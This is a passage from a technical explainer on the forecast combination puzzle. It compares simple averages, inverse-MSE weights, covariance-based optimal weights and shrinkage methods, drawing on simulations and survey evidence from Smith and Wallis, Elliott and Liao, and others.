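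Correlation also directly reduces the variance of the inverse-MSE weight. A shock that gives both forecasters a large error raises Q₁ and Q₂ together, so it barely changes their ratio. With equal variances and normal errors, the variance of the weight is (1 − ρ²)/(4T), which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1.

The factor of 25 describes the weight, not the effect on accuracy. As the correlation rises, the two forecasts become more alike, so an error in the weight reduces accuracy less. For two equally accurate forecasters with an error variance of 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.95 increases the variance of the covariance-based weight 39-fold, from 0.25/T to 9.75/T. The error variance that estimating the weight adds to the combined forecast, V*/T, rises only from 0.5/T to 0.975/T. Even weights such as 1.8 and −0.8 may produce a combined forecast close to the simple average if the two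 forecasts are almost identical.

That reassurance holds only if the forecasts keep agreeing as closely as they did in the past. In the airline data, the two forecasts typically differed by about 9 from January to June 1953, but they differed by 34 in July, which is why the extreme weights did so much harm that month.

Ignoring the covariance can also reduce accuracy. For two forecasts whose variances are known exactly, Claeskens and colleagues show that the error variance under inverse-MSE weights is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the optimal variance, or 2.8 times at ρ = 0.8. The ratio approaches that limit when one forecaster is far less accurate than the other but their errors are highly correlated. Inverse-MSE weights then all but discard the poor forecast, while the optimal weights subtract some of it to cancel part of the better forecaster's error. In the worked example, where the two are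 similar in accuracy, the loss is only 1.6%.

### The explanation by Smith and Wallis and its simulations

Smith and Wallis tested their explanation of the forecast combination puzzle with a small Monte Carlo study, which applies the methods to many artificial data sets. They also derived a large-sample approximation to the variance of the weight. Both supported the popular advice to ignore the covariances.

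They concluded that, with a small number of forecasts, the simple average should be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights, and that if weights are estimated anyway, inverse-MSE weights are better than the optimal formula or its regression version. Claeskens and colleagues quote both conclusions. The worked example shows that neither can hold for every record length and every pair of forecasters. Wallis later applied the first to the case where the forecasters' error variances are "not very different from one another", which he said was common in practice.

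The Monte Carlo design has the advantage that the best weight is known. Each artificial series follows

zₜ = φ₁zₜ₋₁ + φ₂zₜ₋₂ + εₜ

where εₜ is a normal shock with a variance of 1. One forecaster predicts the next value from the latest observation alone. The other uses only the observation before that, as if the data reached them one period late. Each multiplies their observation by the correct autocorrelation, so both are unbiased and all the estimation error comes from the weights. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, the two forecasters are equally accurate and the best weight is exactly 1/2.

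Claeskens and colleagues closely followed one case of this design, using series of 30 observations and a million repetitions for each setting. Each series supplied 28 past errors per forecaster for estimating the weights. The last three columns of the table show their error variances for the combined forecast. The formula 4(1 − ρ²)/(r − 1/r)² gives the break-even length for each pair of forecasters.

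| φ₁, φ₂ | Ratio of standard deviations | ρ | Break-even length | Simple average | Inverse-MSE | Covariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.73 | none | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5, −0.6 | 1.06 | 0.78 | 116 | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 0.5, −0.7 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 27 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.5, −0.1 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 15 | 1.077 | 1.068 | 1.049 |
| 0.5, −0.8 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
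| 0.5, −0.9 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 4 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

The formula predicts these results well, even though the errors in this design are not serially independent. With 28 past errors, covariance-based weights lose to the simple average where the break-even is well above 28, tie where it is 27, and win where it is 15 or less. The pair with a correlation of 0.91 also confirms that high correlation can favour covariance-based weights. They beat the simple average by 2.6% for this pair but only tie with it for the pair with φ₂ = −0.7, whose forecasters differ more in accuracy.

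In all 13 settings with equally accurate forecasters, covariance-based weights had an error variance 3.5% to 4.0% above the simple average's. The rule that estimating the weights raises the error variance by a fraction 1/T gives 3.6% for 28 errors. In the first row of the table, the scatter of the weights added 0.0381 to the variance under covariance-based weights and 0.0028 under inverse-MSE weights. The ratio is about 14, which matches 1/(1 − ρ)² at a correlation of 0.73.

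The simulations also include a case with almost identical forecasts, where φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.1 and the correlation is 0.99. The estimated weights were so erratic that they averaged 0.67 over a million repetitions, although the best weight was 0.50. The combined forecast using these weights was still only 3.7% worse than the simple average.

Inverse-MSE weights perform best overall in the table. They were never more than slightly worse than the simple average, and they achieved most of the possible gain when accuracy differed widely. Someone who has about 30 past errors from two forecasters and doesn't know which row applies would lose little by using these weights.

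### When estimated weights make the combination biased

The V*/T result requires the estimated weight to be independent of the errors to which the combiner applies it. Claeskens and colleagues drop this requirement. They object to deriving the optimal weights as if they were fixed numbers and only then estimating them, and instead treat the weights as random from the start. If w is the weight on the first of two unbiased forecasts, the combined forecast is too high on average by

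cov(w, forecast 1 − forecast 2)

The combination is therefore biased upwards if forecaster 1 tends to get more weight when their forecast is the higher of the two. Claeskens and colleagues expect some covariance between weights and forecasts in practice, because the combiner usually estimates the weights from the same data as the forecasts.

If the errors are independent, there is no bias, because weights based on past errors are then unrelated to the difference between the next two forecasts. Serial dependence alone is not enough to create the bias. The weights depend on squares and products of past errors, so reversing the sign of every error would change the sign of the difference between the forecasts but not the weights. The covariance between the weights and this difference is therefore zero if any path of errors is as likely as the same path with every sign reversed. Blanc relies on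 this symmetry to leave the bias out of his formulas.

A combined forecast can be biased when errors are both persistent and asymmetric. Suppose that forecaster 1 reacts to changes in the economy faster than forecaster 2. In a long recession, forecaster 1 is more accurate and gains weight while making the lower forecasts. In a long boom, forecaster 1 again gains weight but makes the higher forecasts. These effects cancel if recessions and booms mirror each other, but if recessions are deeper, the combined forecast is too low on average, even though neither forecaster is biased.

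Adding a constant to the combination can remove this bias, but the constant must also be estimated. Asymmetry may also mean that w* is no longer the best value for the estimated weight to centre on, and a constant does not fix this. A method whose estimates equal w* on average can then be centred on the wrong weight.

In simulations with symmetric shocks, Claeskens and colleagues found negligible bias, with an average combined error below 0.0004 in every setting. The extra variance was much larger than the bias. When forecast errors are roughly symmetric, the main reason to distrust estimated weights is how much they vary.

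### Combining more than two forecasts

With m forecasts, each of the m − 1 free weights costs about V*/T, for a total of

V*(m − 1)/T

Elliott and Liao use this expression for the conditions most favourable to least squares, in which the covariance matrix never changes. The expression excludes any loss of accuracy from changes in the best weights.

The approximation becomes too optimistic when m is not small compared with T. For unbiased forecasters with normal errors, the exact expected MSE of the covariance-based combination is V* multiplied by

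(T − 1)/(T − m)

The table shows the increase over V*.

| Forecasts | Approximation, T = 20 | Exact, T = 20 | Exact, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| 4 | 15% | 19% | 3% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 10% |
| 15 | 70% | 280% | 16% |
| 19 | 90% | 1,800% | 22% |

The exact figure grows without limit as m approaches T. With as many forecasts as periods, the combiner can still calculate the weights, but the expected squared error is infinite. This happens because the sample covariance matrix can be nearly singular. By chance, some mixture of the forecasters' past errors almost cancels out, and the formula puts very large positive and negative weights on that mixture. Misallocating weight between highly correlated forecasts adds little to the squared error, but that doesn't help here because D has already cancelled out of the figure.

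Clemen and Winkler's combined growth forecast of −9.012 came from four forecasts and five past periods. The expected MSE is 1.6 times the minimum under the approximation, but 4 times the minimum under the exact formula. If a combiner also estimates each forecaster's mean error from the five periods, the denominator in the exact formula falls to zero and the expected MSE is infinite.

Elliott and Liao's simulations, which use 100 past periods, agree with the exact factor. In one setting with eight forecasts, the optimal weights had an MSE of 1.375. For estimated weights, the approximation gives 1.471 and the exact factor gives 1.480, which matches the simulated average. With three forecasts and the same optimal MSE, the approximation was accurate to within 0.001.

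Setting the estimation cost equal to the simple average's own loss gives a break-even record of

T = m + (m − 1)V* / (MSE of the simple average − V*)

Blanc's version uses m + 1 instead of m because he allows for estimated means. If the simple average's MSE is 5% above the minimum, the required record is 22 periods for two forecasts, 85 for five and 190 for ten, which is more than 47 years of quarterly data. Adding forecasts may also widen the gap between the simple average and the optimum, but the gap would have to grow in proportion to m − 1 to keep the required record from getting much longer.

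Inverse-MSE weights behave very differently as forecasts are added. For m equally accurate forecasters with an error variance of 1, normal errors and the same correlation between every pair, their estimation cost is about

2(1 − ρ)(1 − ρ²)(m − 1)/(m²T)

Estimating inverse-MSE weights adds less to the combined forecast's MSE as the number of forecasters, m, grows beyond two, because each weight becomes smaller and the chance errors in the individual MSEs tend to average out. With ten forecasters, 20 periods and a correlation of 0.8, it adds about 0.0006. Estimating covariance-based weights adds 0.74, nearly as much as the minimum MSE of 0.82. The case for ignoring covariances is therefore much stronger with ten forecasters than with two, as long as the forecasters are similar enough for inverse-MSE weights to have little weight bias.

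A better estimation method cannot remove the penalty entirely. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* discusses results by Yang from 2004 on the smallest extra error that any method can guarantee, without assuming that the forecasts are unbiased or that their errors are stable. Qian and colleagues report that, when T exceeds m², matching the best weighted combination within a restricted set of weights adds error of the order of m log(1 + T/m)/T, while matching the best single forecast adds only log(m)/T. These are rates, not exact amounts, but the first grows almost in proportion to m, the number of forecasts, and the second grows very slowly. A combiner can reduce the extra error by accepting some bias in the weights, for instance by shrinking them towards the simple average, but then loses the guarantee of approaching the best weights.

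Smith and Wallis also considered large numbers of forecasts, using Stock and Watson's 2003 study of how forecasts based on leading indicators performed during the 2001 recession. When there are many forecasts, each equal weight is very small, and Smith and Wallis argued that using the simple average can improve accuracy because it introduces a small bias but avoids a larger estimation variance. In Stock and Watson's data, however, they found that the simple average's advantage had "no practical significance". An advantage that small is hard to reconcile with the accuracy lost by estimating a full covariance matrix for many forecasts, but it is about the size the algebra implies when the competing weights ignore the covariances.

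## Estimating how much better weights could gain

Estimating covariance-based weights raises the expected MSE by about (m − 1)/T of its minimum, V*. For four forecasters and 60 past periods, that is 5%. A cost of this size can make the simple average the better choice only if the optimal weights, known exactly, would improve on it by less than 5%. Elliott and Liao observe that most research on the puzzle has concentrated on the cost of estimation, and they set out to measure the available gain,

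(MSE of the simple average − V*) / V*

which a combiner can compare directly with (m − 1)/T.

### When the simple average is already optimal

The gain is zero exactly when the rows of the covariance matrix have equal sums, the condition given earlier. This is true if all the forecasters have the same error variance and every pair has the same covariance, but many other matrices also meet the condition. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition as a requirement that a column of ones be an eigenvector of the matrix, which means that multiplying the matrix by that column gives a multiple of the column.

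This matrix for four forecasters follows a pattern from Elliott and Liao. Each forecaster has an error variance of 1, but the correlations differ.

| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |

The simple average's MSE is the sum of all 16 entries divided by 16, or 0.65. Moving a weight of 0.1 from forecaster 2 to forecaster 1 adds 0.1(e₁ − e₂) to the combined error. A row sum divided by four is the covariance between that forecaster's error and the simple average's error. Because the row sums are equal, the added term is uncorrelated with the simple average's error, so it raises the MSE by its own variance, 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, to 0.658. Any other shift of weight raises the MSE for the same reason.

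With two forecasters, the rows of the covariance matrix have equal sums only if the variances are equal. With three or more, a less accurate forecaster can have an equal optimal weight if its errors are less correlated with the others'. For example, suppose the variances are 1.2, 1 and 1, the first forecaster's covariance with each of the others is 0.5, and the other two have a covariance of 0.7. All three rows then sum to 2.2, so the optimal weights are equal.

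There is a way to check this condition without calculating covariances. Feng and colleagues use a formula in which the MSE of a combination equals the weighted average of the individual MSEs minus a term for disagreement. That term adds up, over all pairs, the product of the two weights and the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. It follows that the row sums are equal if every forecaster has the same value of

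MSE − average squared difference from all m forecasts

where the average includes a zero for the forecaster's difference from themselves. Equally accurate forecasters therefore deserve equal weights if each is, on average, equally far from the rest. A proposition in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) covers the special case in which every pair is equally far apart.

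Real forecasters will not meet the condition exactly, and it is hard to tell from the matrix whether a small departure matters. Feng and colleagues compare the matrix's largest eigenvalue with its average row sum, and treat close agreement as evidence that equal weights are nearly optimal. This can mislead when errors are highly correlated. For example, if two forecasters have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.99, the largest eigenvalue is 2.199 and the average row sum is 2.194. Yet the optimal weights, 3.78 and −2.78, give an MSE of 0.75, while equal weights give 1.10, which is 46% higher.

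### The shock that nobody could forecast

Elliott and Liao split each forecast error into a common shock and the forecaster's own noise. The shock is the error that the best possible forecast from the available information would still make, and the noise is the difference between that forecast and the forecaster's own. The two parts are uncorrelated by definition, because the best possible forecast would already include any noise that helped to predict the shock.

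As the example with two forecasters showed, a larger shock raises V* without changing the optimal weights or the amount by which the simple average's MSE exceeds V*. The relative gain therefore shrinks.

Elliott earlier illustrated this with three forecasters whose own noise has variances of 1, 5 and 5 and covariances of 0.2. The optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, regardless of the size of the common shock. In his simulations, the combiner estimated the weights from 40 periods at first and up to 79 by the end. The second column of the table follows from the algebra, and the other results are his.

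| Standard deviation of the shock | Gain with known weights | Gain with estimated weights | Tests rejecting equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 26% | 100% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 85% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% | 56% |
| 4 | 3% | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | 1% | −2.5% | 18% |

The difference between the two gains is close to the average loss in accuracy from estimating two free weights from these records, about 3.5%. The last column shows that rejecting equal weights in a significance test doesn't mean the estimated weights will do better. With a shock of 4, the test would correctly reject equal weights as optimal more than a third of the time, but the simple average would still do slightly better.

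*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* attributes a different explanation to Huang and Lee (2010), in which the optimal weights are nearly equal because the forecasts have little predictive content. In Elliott's example, the optimal weights are far from equal and the gain still disappears.

Elliott looked for the effect in seven US macroeconomic series, reasoning that the unforecastable part of the error grows with the forecast horizon. He combined forecasts from three simple models. In six of the seven series, estimated weights performed worse relative to the simple average at four quarters ahead than at one. For unemployment, the simple average's MSE was 14% higher than that of the estimated weights at one quarter and 3% higher at four. This is weak support, since only one of the 21 comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level. For GDP, the simple average went from level with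 the estimated weights to 13% ahead. A vanishing gain from better weights could explain a change that large only if the weights were estimated from the equivalent of about 14 independent periods. Overlapping errors or unstable weights may explain the rest.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they forecast the return on US shares over Treasury bills from 13 predictors. Estimated optimal weights did badly one and three months ahead but were among the best methods at 12 and 24 months. They forecast the average return over the whole horizon, so monthly shocks partly cancel and slow-moving predictors may explain more of the rest. The test period of about 12 and a half years contains only six non-overlapping 24-month spans, so the long-horizon result rests on few independent outcomes. Even so, horizon alone is an unreliable guide to the size of the common shock.

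### Evidence from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters

The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects predictions of US macroeconomic variables every quarter from a changing panel. Elliott and Liao used its forecasts of real GDP from the end of 1968 to the end of 2019. They found 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made predictions in more than 40 of the same periods, and compared the simple average with estimated optimal weights for each group. The estimated weights necessarily did better in sample in every group, but the simple average did better out of sample in about half of them.

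Elliott's earlier version of the test favoured the simple average more strongly. He used forecasts from 1980 onwards, accepted groups with as few as 15 shared periods, and estimated the weights from the first two-thirds of each record. The simple average won in 64% of 9,015 groups. Shorter records are a likely reason, because estimating two free weights from ten periods adds at least 20% to the expected MSE. Many of the groups share forecasters and recessions, so both counts are weaker evidence than they would be if the thousands of groups were independent.

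To find out how large the gain could be, Elliott and Liao also looked at pairs of forecasters with at least 40 shared periods. The forecasters in a pair usually had similar variances, and the correlations between them were all positive and mostly high. These figures describe the forecasters' own noise, which nobody can observe directly. Elliott and Liao estimated it by treating the prediction of a simple model, in which each value of GDP growth depends on the one before, as the best possible forecast. Professional forecasters presumably know things that this model omits. Anything they all know would count as shared noise, so the true correlations may be lower than these estimates. With the raw errors, which include the common shock, the correlations were even higher and the variances more alike.

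### How large the gain is under these restrictions

Elliott and Liao used the survey to justify two restrictions, that all forecasters have the same variance and that no pair's noise is negatively correlated. They added a third, that no optimal weight is negative. They drew correlation matrices at random from those that met all three, with a common shock as large as each forecaster's own noise. The vast majority of the gains were below 5%. With seven forecasters, the loss from estimating the weights was 6% at T = 100, which exceeded nearly all the gains, and 3% at T = 200 (50 years of quarterly data), which exceeded about 90% of them.

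These percentages depend on how the matrices were drawn, so they are not the odds that a particular group of forecasters offers a small gain. Elliott and Liao therefore also worked out which matrix is worst for the simple average under the same restrictions.

In the worst case, m₁ of the forecasters have uncorrelated noise, and the rest nearly duplicate one another. Each duplicate has a correlation of 1/m₁ with every independent forecaster. The best combination is then the simple average of the independent forecasters, with no weight on the duplicates. If each forecaster's noise has a variance of 1, the noise in that average has a variance of 1/m₁, and its covariance with a duplicate's noise is also 1/m₁. A duplicate's noise therefore equals the average's noise plus a part uncorrelated with it, and giving the duplicates any weight only adds that uncorrelated part.

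The simple average of the whole group is less accurate because it counts nearly the same forecast several times. The table applies Elliott and Liao's formula to seven forecasters, with a correlation of 0.99 among the near-duplicates.

| Independent forecasters | Near-duplicates | Gain without a common shock | Gain with a shock as large as own noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 4 | 65% | 16% |
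| 4 | 3 | 55% | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 6 | 1 | 10% | 1% |

Estimating the weights at T = 100 causes a loss of 6%, so it is worthwhile in the first three rows and not in the last two. The gains also shrink quickly if the forecasters assumed to be independent have slightly correlated errors. For three forecasters without a common shock, Elliott calculated a maximum gain of 11%, which falls below 6% when the best two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

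A combiner can often spot near-duplicates by looking at the forecasts, and can deal with them without estimating weights. In the third row, averaging the three duplicates first and treating the result as a single forecast reduces the remaining gain from 11% to 2.4%. This works only if the combiner can recognise the duplicates, which may be harder when forecasters share a method but differ in small judgements.

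Adding forecasters does not necessarily increase the gain. Elliott and Liao show that if the largest eigenvalue of the own-noise matrix stays bounded as the group grows, the noise averages out under either set of weights, and both MSEs approach the variance of the common shock. Duplicates violate this condition when they remain a fixed share of the group. When the shock is as large as the own noise, the gain in a very large group levels off at about 4% if duplicates make up a fifth of the group, and at more than 60% if they make up four-fifths.

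### What happens without the restrictions

Equal variances are plausible for a survey whose weaker members tend to drop out, but much less so for a set of models or a mix of models and human judgement. In Elliott's example with variances of 1, 5 and 5, the gain is 31% when the shock has a variance of 1. Gains from unequal variances are the easiest to obtain, since inverse-MSE weights or dropping the worst forecasters will often provide much of the improvement.

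Negative correlations in own noise increase the gain because some errors offset each other. In the worst case for three forecasters, the two good ones have uncorrelated noise, and the gain is 3.7% with a shared shock of equal size. If their noise instead has a correlation of −0.5, and the third forecaster's noise has a correlation of 0.25 with each of theirs, the gain is 6.7%. With the shared shock included, the two good forecasters' errors have a correlation of +0.25, so the combiner can't rule this case out just because past errors are positively correlated.

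The restriction on negative weights matters most. Elliott and Liao repeated their random draws without it, and their average MSEs imply these gains:

| Forecasters | Estimation cost, T = 100 | Average gain, no negative optimal weights | Average gain, any optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 5 | 4% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 6 | 5% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 7 | 6% | 1.6% | 12% |

In the last column, the gain from better weights is about twice the loss from estimating them, so estimated weights now forecast better, on average, than the simple average. The gain and the loss would be roughly equal at T = 50.

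This restriction is hard to defend with the survey evidence. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, conclude that negative weights arise when forecasters have similar variances and highly correlated errors, which is how Elliott and Liao describe the survey's members. In his earlier paper, Elliott justified ruling out negative weights partly by the simple average's good record in practice. This is somewhat circular, because the small gains that follow from the restriction are supposed to explain that record.

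Radchenko and colleagues also found larger gains among real forecasters. Using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they estimated optimal weights but limited how negative any weight could be, choosing the limit from past data. Compared with equal weights, this improved forecasts of inflation by more than 10%, of GDP growth by up to 20% and of unemployment by more than 20%. These figures come from the more successful cases, but they show that gains can exceed 5%. By contrast, when Liu and Vasnev combined forecasts from the US survey for 2000 to 2019, the estimated optimal combination did slightly worse than the mean forecast. Small gains are therefore a reasonable starting assumption for the US survey's GDP forecasts, but not for every panel of experts.

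### Signs of a large gain in a past record

If the optimal weights are all non-negative, individual MSEs and the differences between forecasts are enough to put a ceiling on the gain. The simple average's MSE exceeds V* by at most

(average MSE − lowest MSE) + [(m − 1)/2m] × (largest D − average D)

where D is the mean squared difference between the forecasts of a pair. This follows from the formula that Feng and colleagues use. No such combination can have a weighted average MSE below that of the best forecaster, or benefit more from disagreement than equal weights would if every pair were as far apart as the most distant one.

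Suppose five forecasters have an average MSE of 4 and the best has 3.9, while D averages 0.5 and is 0.8 for the most distant pair. The simple average's MSE is 4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.8, and the ceiling is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22. V* is then at least 3.58, so the gain is at most 6.1%. With 65 periods or fewer, estimating four free weights raises the MSE by more than that, so the combiner can stop there. Chance differences between forecasters usually increase both bracketed differences in the formula, so a ceiling estimated from a short record is more likely to be too high than too low.

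A large potential gain is a reason to look further. The most promising records have one forecaster who is clearly more accurate than the rest, or a group of nearly identical forecasts and a few that differ from them. It also helps if the forecasts differ widely relative to the size of their errors, because then the common shock doesn't account for most of the error. If forecasts typically differ by 0.3 percentage points and miss the outcome by 2, most of the error is shared, and non-negative weights can do little to reduce it.

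The ceiling does not apply when weights can be negative. With two forecasters, one weight is negative when the average product of their errors is greater than the better forecaster's MSE. The gain for a pair is one divided by the break-even length calculated earlier. If the standard deviations of their errors differ by 10%, the gain is 2.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, 9% at 0.95 and 46% at 0.99. Twenty past periods are too few to reliably tell a correlation of 0.95 from one of 0.99, so an apparent gain from negative weights is more trustworthy if it appears separately in the first and second halves of a long record.

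## Choosing a method between the simple average and full covariance weights

Some methods fall between the simple average and unrestricted covariance-based weights. They use only part of the information in past errors, which biases the weights somewhat but reduces their estimation variance.

### Methods that ignore the covariances

The simple average gives every forecaster the same weight, so its accuracy depends on who is in the group. Qian and colleagues illustrate this in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* with a simulated outcome and 20 possible predictors. They fitted one regression model of each size, ranked the models on the first half of the data, and combined the best ones using either the simple average or AFTER, a method that shifts weight quickly towards the forecaster with the smallest past errors. When they combined only the best two models, the two methods' MSEs were within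 1% of each other. When they combined the best 16, AFTER's MSE was 2.6% to 5.5% lower. The simple average may therefore owe part of its good record to researchers who discard weak models before combining. If the same member of the group keeps forecasting better than the simple average, equal weights are probably wrong.

Inverse-MSE weights are a practical default once there is a modest record of past errors. The combiner can calculate them even when the record covers fewer periods than there are forecasters. They would be optimal if the forecasters' errors were uncorrelated, which is rarely true. Clemen and Winkler found this assumption hard to justify for their econometric models, but noted that it keeps the weights fairly close together unless the models differ widely in accuracy.

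The main weakness of inverse-MSE weights is that they do not account for duplicate forecasts. If two of three equally accurate forecasters always submit the same number, that number gets two-thirds of the weight.

### Online weighting by past loss

Another way to avoid covariances is to update the weights after each outcome. The combiner multiplies each forecaster's weight by

exp(−η × latest loss)

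and rescales the weights to sum to one. The loss is usually a squared error divided by some typical squared error, and η sets how fast the weights move.

The two forecasters from the earlier calculations have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, so their average losses are 1 and 1.21. Starting from equal weights with η = 0.1, the weight on the better forecaster would typically reach 0.60 after 20 periods, 0.73 after 48 and 0.89 after 100. It keeps rising towards 1, past the best weight of 0.73, because the method is designed to match the best single forecaster, not the best combination. The method's total loss is guaranteed to exceed the best forecaster's by at most a constant times √(T log m), provided that losses are bounded and η suits the length of the record.

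This method suits someone who mainly wants to avoid making a good forecast worse. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) used it to combine an existing forecast with two automatically corrected versions. Across 28 pairs of data sets and forecasting models, the largest increase in MSE over the original forecast was 0.15% and the largest reduction was 11.5%. For electricity demand in seven European zones, the combination reduced the MSE in every zone, while a corrected version used alone sometimes doubled it.

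Kim and colleagues also report failures. In one test, no outcomes arrived for the first 96 periods, so a poor corrected forecast kept half the weight and the combination finished 5.8% worse than the original forecast. Setting the initial weights from earlier data fixed this. When the combination learned from provisional demand figures but was judged on the final ones, it improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones. All the corrected forecasts had learned the same bias, which averaging could not remove.

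### Averaging the best subset

Elliott and Liao propose averaging a subset of the forecasts. The combiner calculates the past MSE of the simple average for every possible subset, including the full group, and keeps the subset with the lowest MSE. The method follows from their finding that, when the simple average does worst under their restrictions, the best weights are equal within a subset and zero elsewhere.

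The search over subsets uses the covariances indirectly, because the MSE of an average depends on how its members' errors move together. It never inverts a covariance matrix, so it cannot produce extreme weights. But seven forecasters give 120 subsets of two or more, and 20 give over a million, so the winning subset may have won by luck. Luck is a more likely explanation if the chosen subset changes whenever a few new periods of data are added.

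### Shrinking the weights towards 1/m

In 1990 Diebold and Pauly proposed using equal weights as prior information and moving the estimated weights towards them. For each forecaster, the shrunken weight is

1/m + s × (estimated weight − 1/m)

where s is the share of the estimated departure from equality that the combiner keeps. The result is the simple average if s is 0 and the covariance-based weights if s is 1.

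Suppose 20 past errors from the same two forecasters give an estimated weight of 1.06 on the better one, about one standard deviation above the true optimum of 0.73. Shrinking this estimate toward 0.5 with s = 1/3 gives 0.5 + 0.56/3 = 0.69. An estimate one standard deviation too low, 0.41, becomes 0.47.

To see what this does on average, let B be the amount by which the simple average's MSE exceeds the minimum, and let C be the expected increase from estimating the weights. If the estimates are right on average, shrinkage raises the expected MSE above the minimum by

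(1 − s)²B + s²C

Here B is 0.0245 and C is 0.0484 with 20 periods or 0.0097 with 100.

| Method | Extra MSE, T = 20 | Extra MSE, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average (s = 0) | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.0175 | 0.0159 |
| Shrinkage, s = 1/3 | 0.0163 | 0.0120 |
| Shrinkage, s = 2/3 | 0.0242 | 0.0070 |
| Covariance-based weights (s = 1) | 0.0484 | 0.0097 |

The simple average and the estimated covariance weights can also be blended. The best share to give the covariance weights is B/(B + C), where B is the extra MSE from using the simple average and C is the extra MSE from estimating the weights. That share is 34% with 20 periods of data and 72% with 100. At about 40 periods, the two methods have the same extra MSE, and an equal blend cuts it in half.

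The same formula works for any number of forecasters. Dividing B and C by the minimum MSE gives a version that is easier to use:

s = gain / (gain + (m − 1)/T)

where the gain is the percentage by which the simple average's MSE exceeds the minimum. With four forecasters, 60 periods and an expected gain of 5%, s is one half.

The gain is unknown, and estimating it from the same record brings back much of the noise that shrinkage is meant to remove. But s doesn't have to be exact, because shrinkage beats the simple average for any s up to twice the best value. Setting s too low is therefore safer than setting it too high. If the shrunken weights are still erratic, s is too high.

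### Bayesian weights

Clemen and Winkler's Bayesian method starts from a prior covariance matrix in which the forecasters are exchangeable, meaning that they all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. The prior counts as α periods of data, and the sample matrix is estimated from T periods. The method averages the inverses of the two matrices, with weights of α and T, and puts the result into the optimal-weight formula.

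With this prior, the method is equivalent to shrinking the weights. Its share is

s = (T/V) / (T/V + α/V₀)

where V is the minimum MSE calculated from the sample matrix and V₀ is the simple average's MSE under the prior. If V and V₀ are equal and α = T, the weights move halfway to equality. In a short record V is usually too low, because the weights were fitted to the same errors, so the method shrinks less than α suggests.

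One advantage is that α has a clear meaning, as the length of record the combiner would need before trusting the data as much as the assumption of equality. Clemen and Winkler tried values from 4 to 100 with a prior correlation of 0.7, and the larger values performed slightly better. They also suggest assuming exchangeability only within groups, such as econometric models and expert judgements. This is useful when accuracy clearly differs between groups but not within them.

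### Shrinking the covariance matrix

The combiner can also apply shrinkage before calculating the weights. A common version keeps the sample variances and multiplies every covariance by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and can be estimated from the data with a formula. For unbiased forecasters, λ = 1 gives inverse-MSE weights. Any λ above 0 makes the covariance matrix invertible, even when there are fewer periods than forecasters.

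Small values of λ have a large effect when errors are highly correlated. In the example with two forecasters, the weight on the better one falls from 0.73 at λ = 0 to 0.55 at λ = 1. More than a third of that drop occurs by λ = 0.1, where the weight is 0.67. The early drop is large because the first cuts to the covariance do most to enlarge the small denominator that makes the weights unstable.

More elaborate shrinkage methods adjust each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix separately. Girolimetto (2026), in *Forecast combination under temporal constraints*, tested three of them on electricity prices in Germany and Spain from 2021 to 2024. Four models each predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices and their averages over longer blocks, for a total of 60 forecasts per model. The method combined the models' forecasts and made the hourly and block forecasts consistent with each other. The choice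 of shrinkage made almost no difference, but the choice of which covariances to estimate mattered a lot. The table shows the mean absolute error of the hourly forecasts, with linear shrinkage wherever the method estimated covariances.

| Covariances estimated | Variances and covariances | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 21.28 | 15.36 |
| Between models, for the same price | 600 | 22.30 | 16.76 |
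| Within each model, across prices | 7,320 | 20.49 | 15.04 |
| All | 28,920 | 22.14 | 16.15 |

The covariances within each model help make its hourly and block forecasts consistent. The first two rows are the relevant comparison for someone combining forecasts of a single quantity. Including the covariances between models raised the error by 5% in Germany and 9% in Spain.

This supports ignoring covariances, but estimation variance is unlikely to be the reason. With four models and 1,085 days of errors, estimating the weights should raise the MSE by only about 0.3%. A more likely cause is that the method calculated covariances from each model's errors on the data it was trained on. A model that overfits looks more accurate on that data than it will be on new data. It is therefore better to calculate weights from forecasts made before the outcomes were known.

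### Negative weights

The optimal-weight formula gives the less accurate of two forecasters a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. For standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, that ratio is 0.91, so a correlation of 0.95 produces weights of 1.375 and −0.375.

These weights are correct but hard to estimate. With 20 periods, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.64, so we can't reliably tell whether the second weight is negative. The possible gain is also small, since the optimal combination's MSE is only 1.7% below that of the better forecaster alone.

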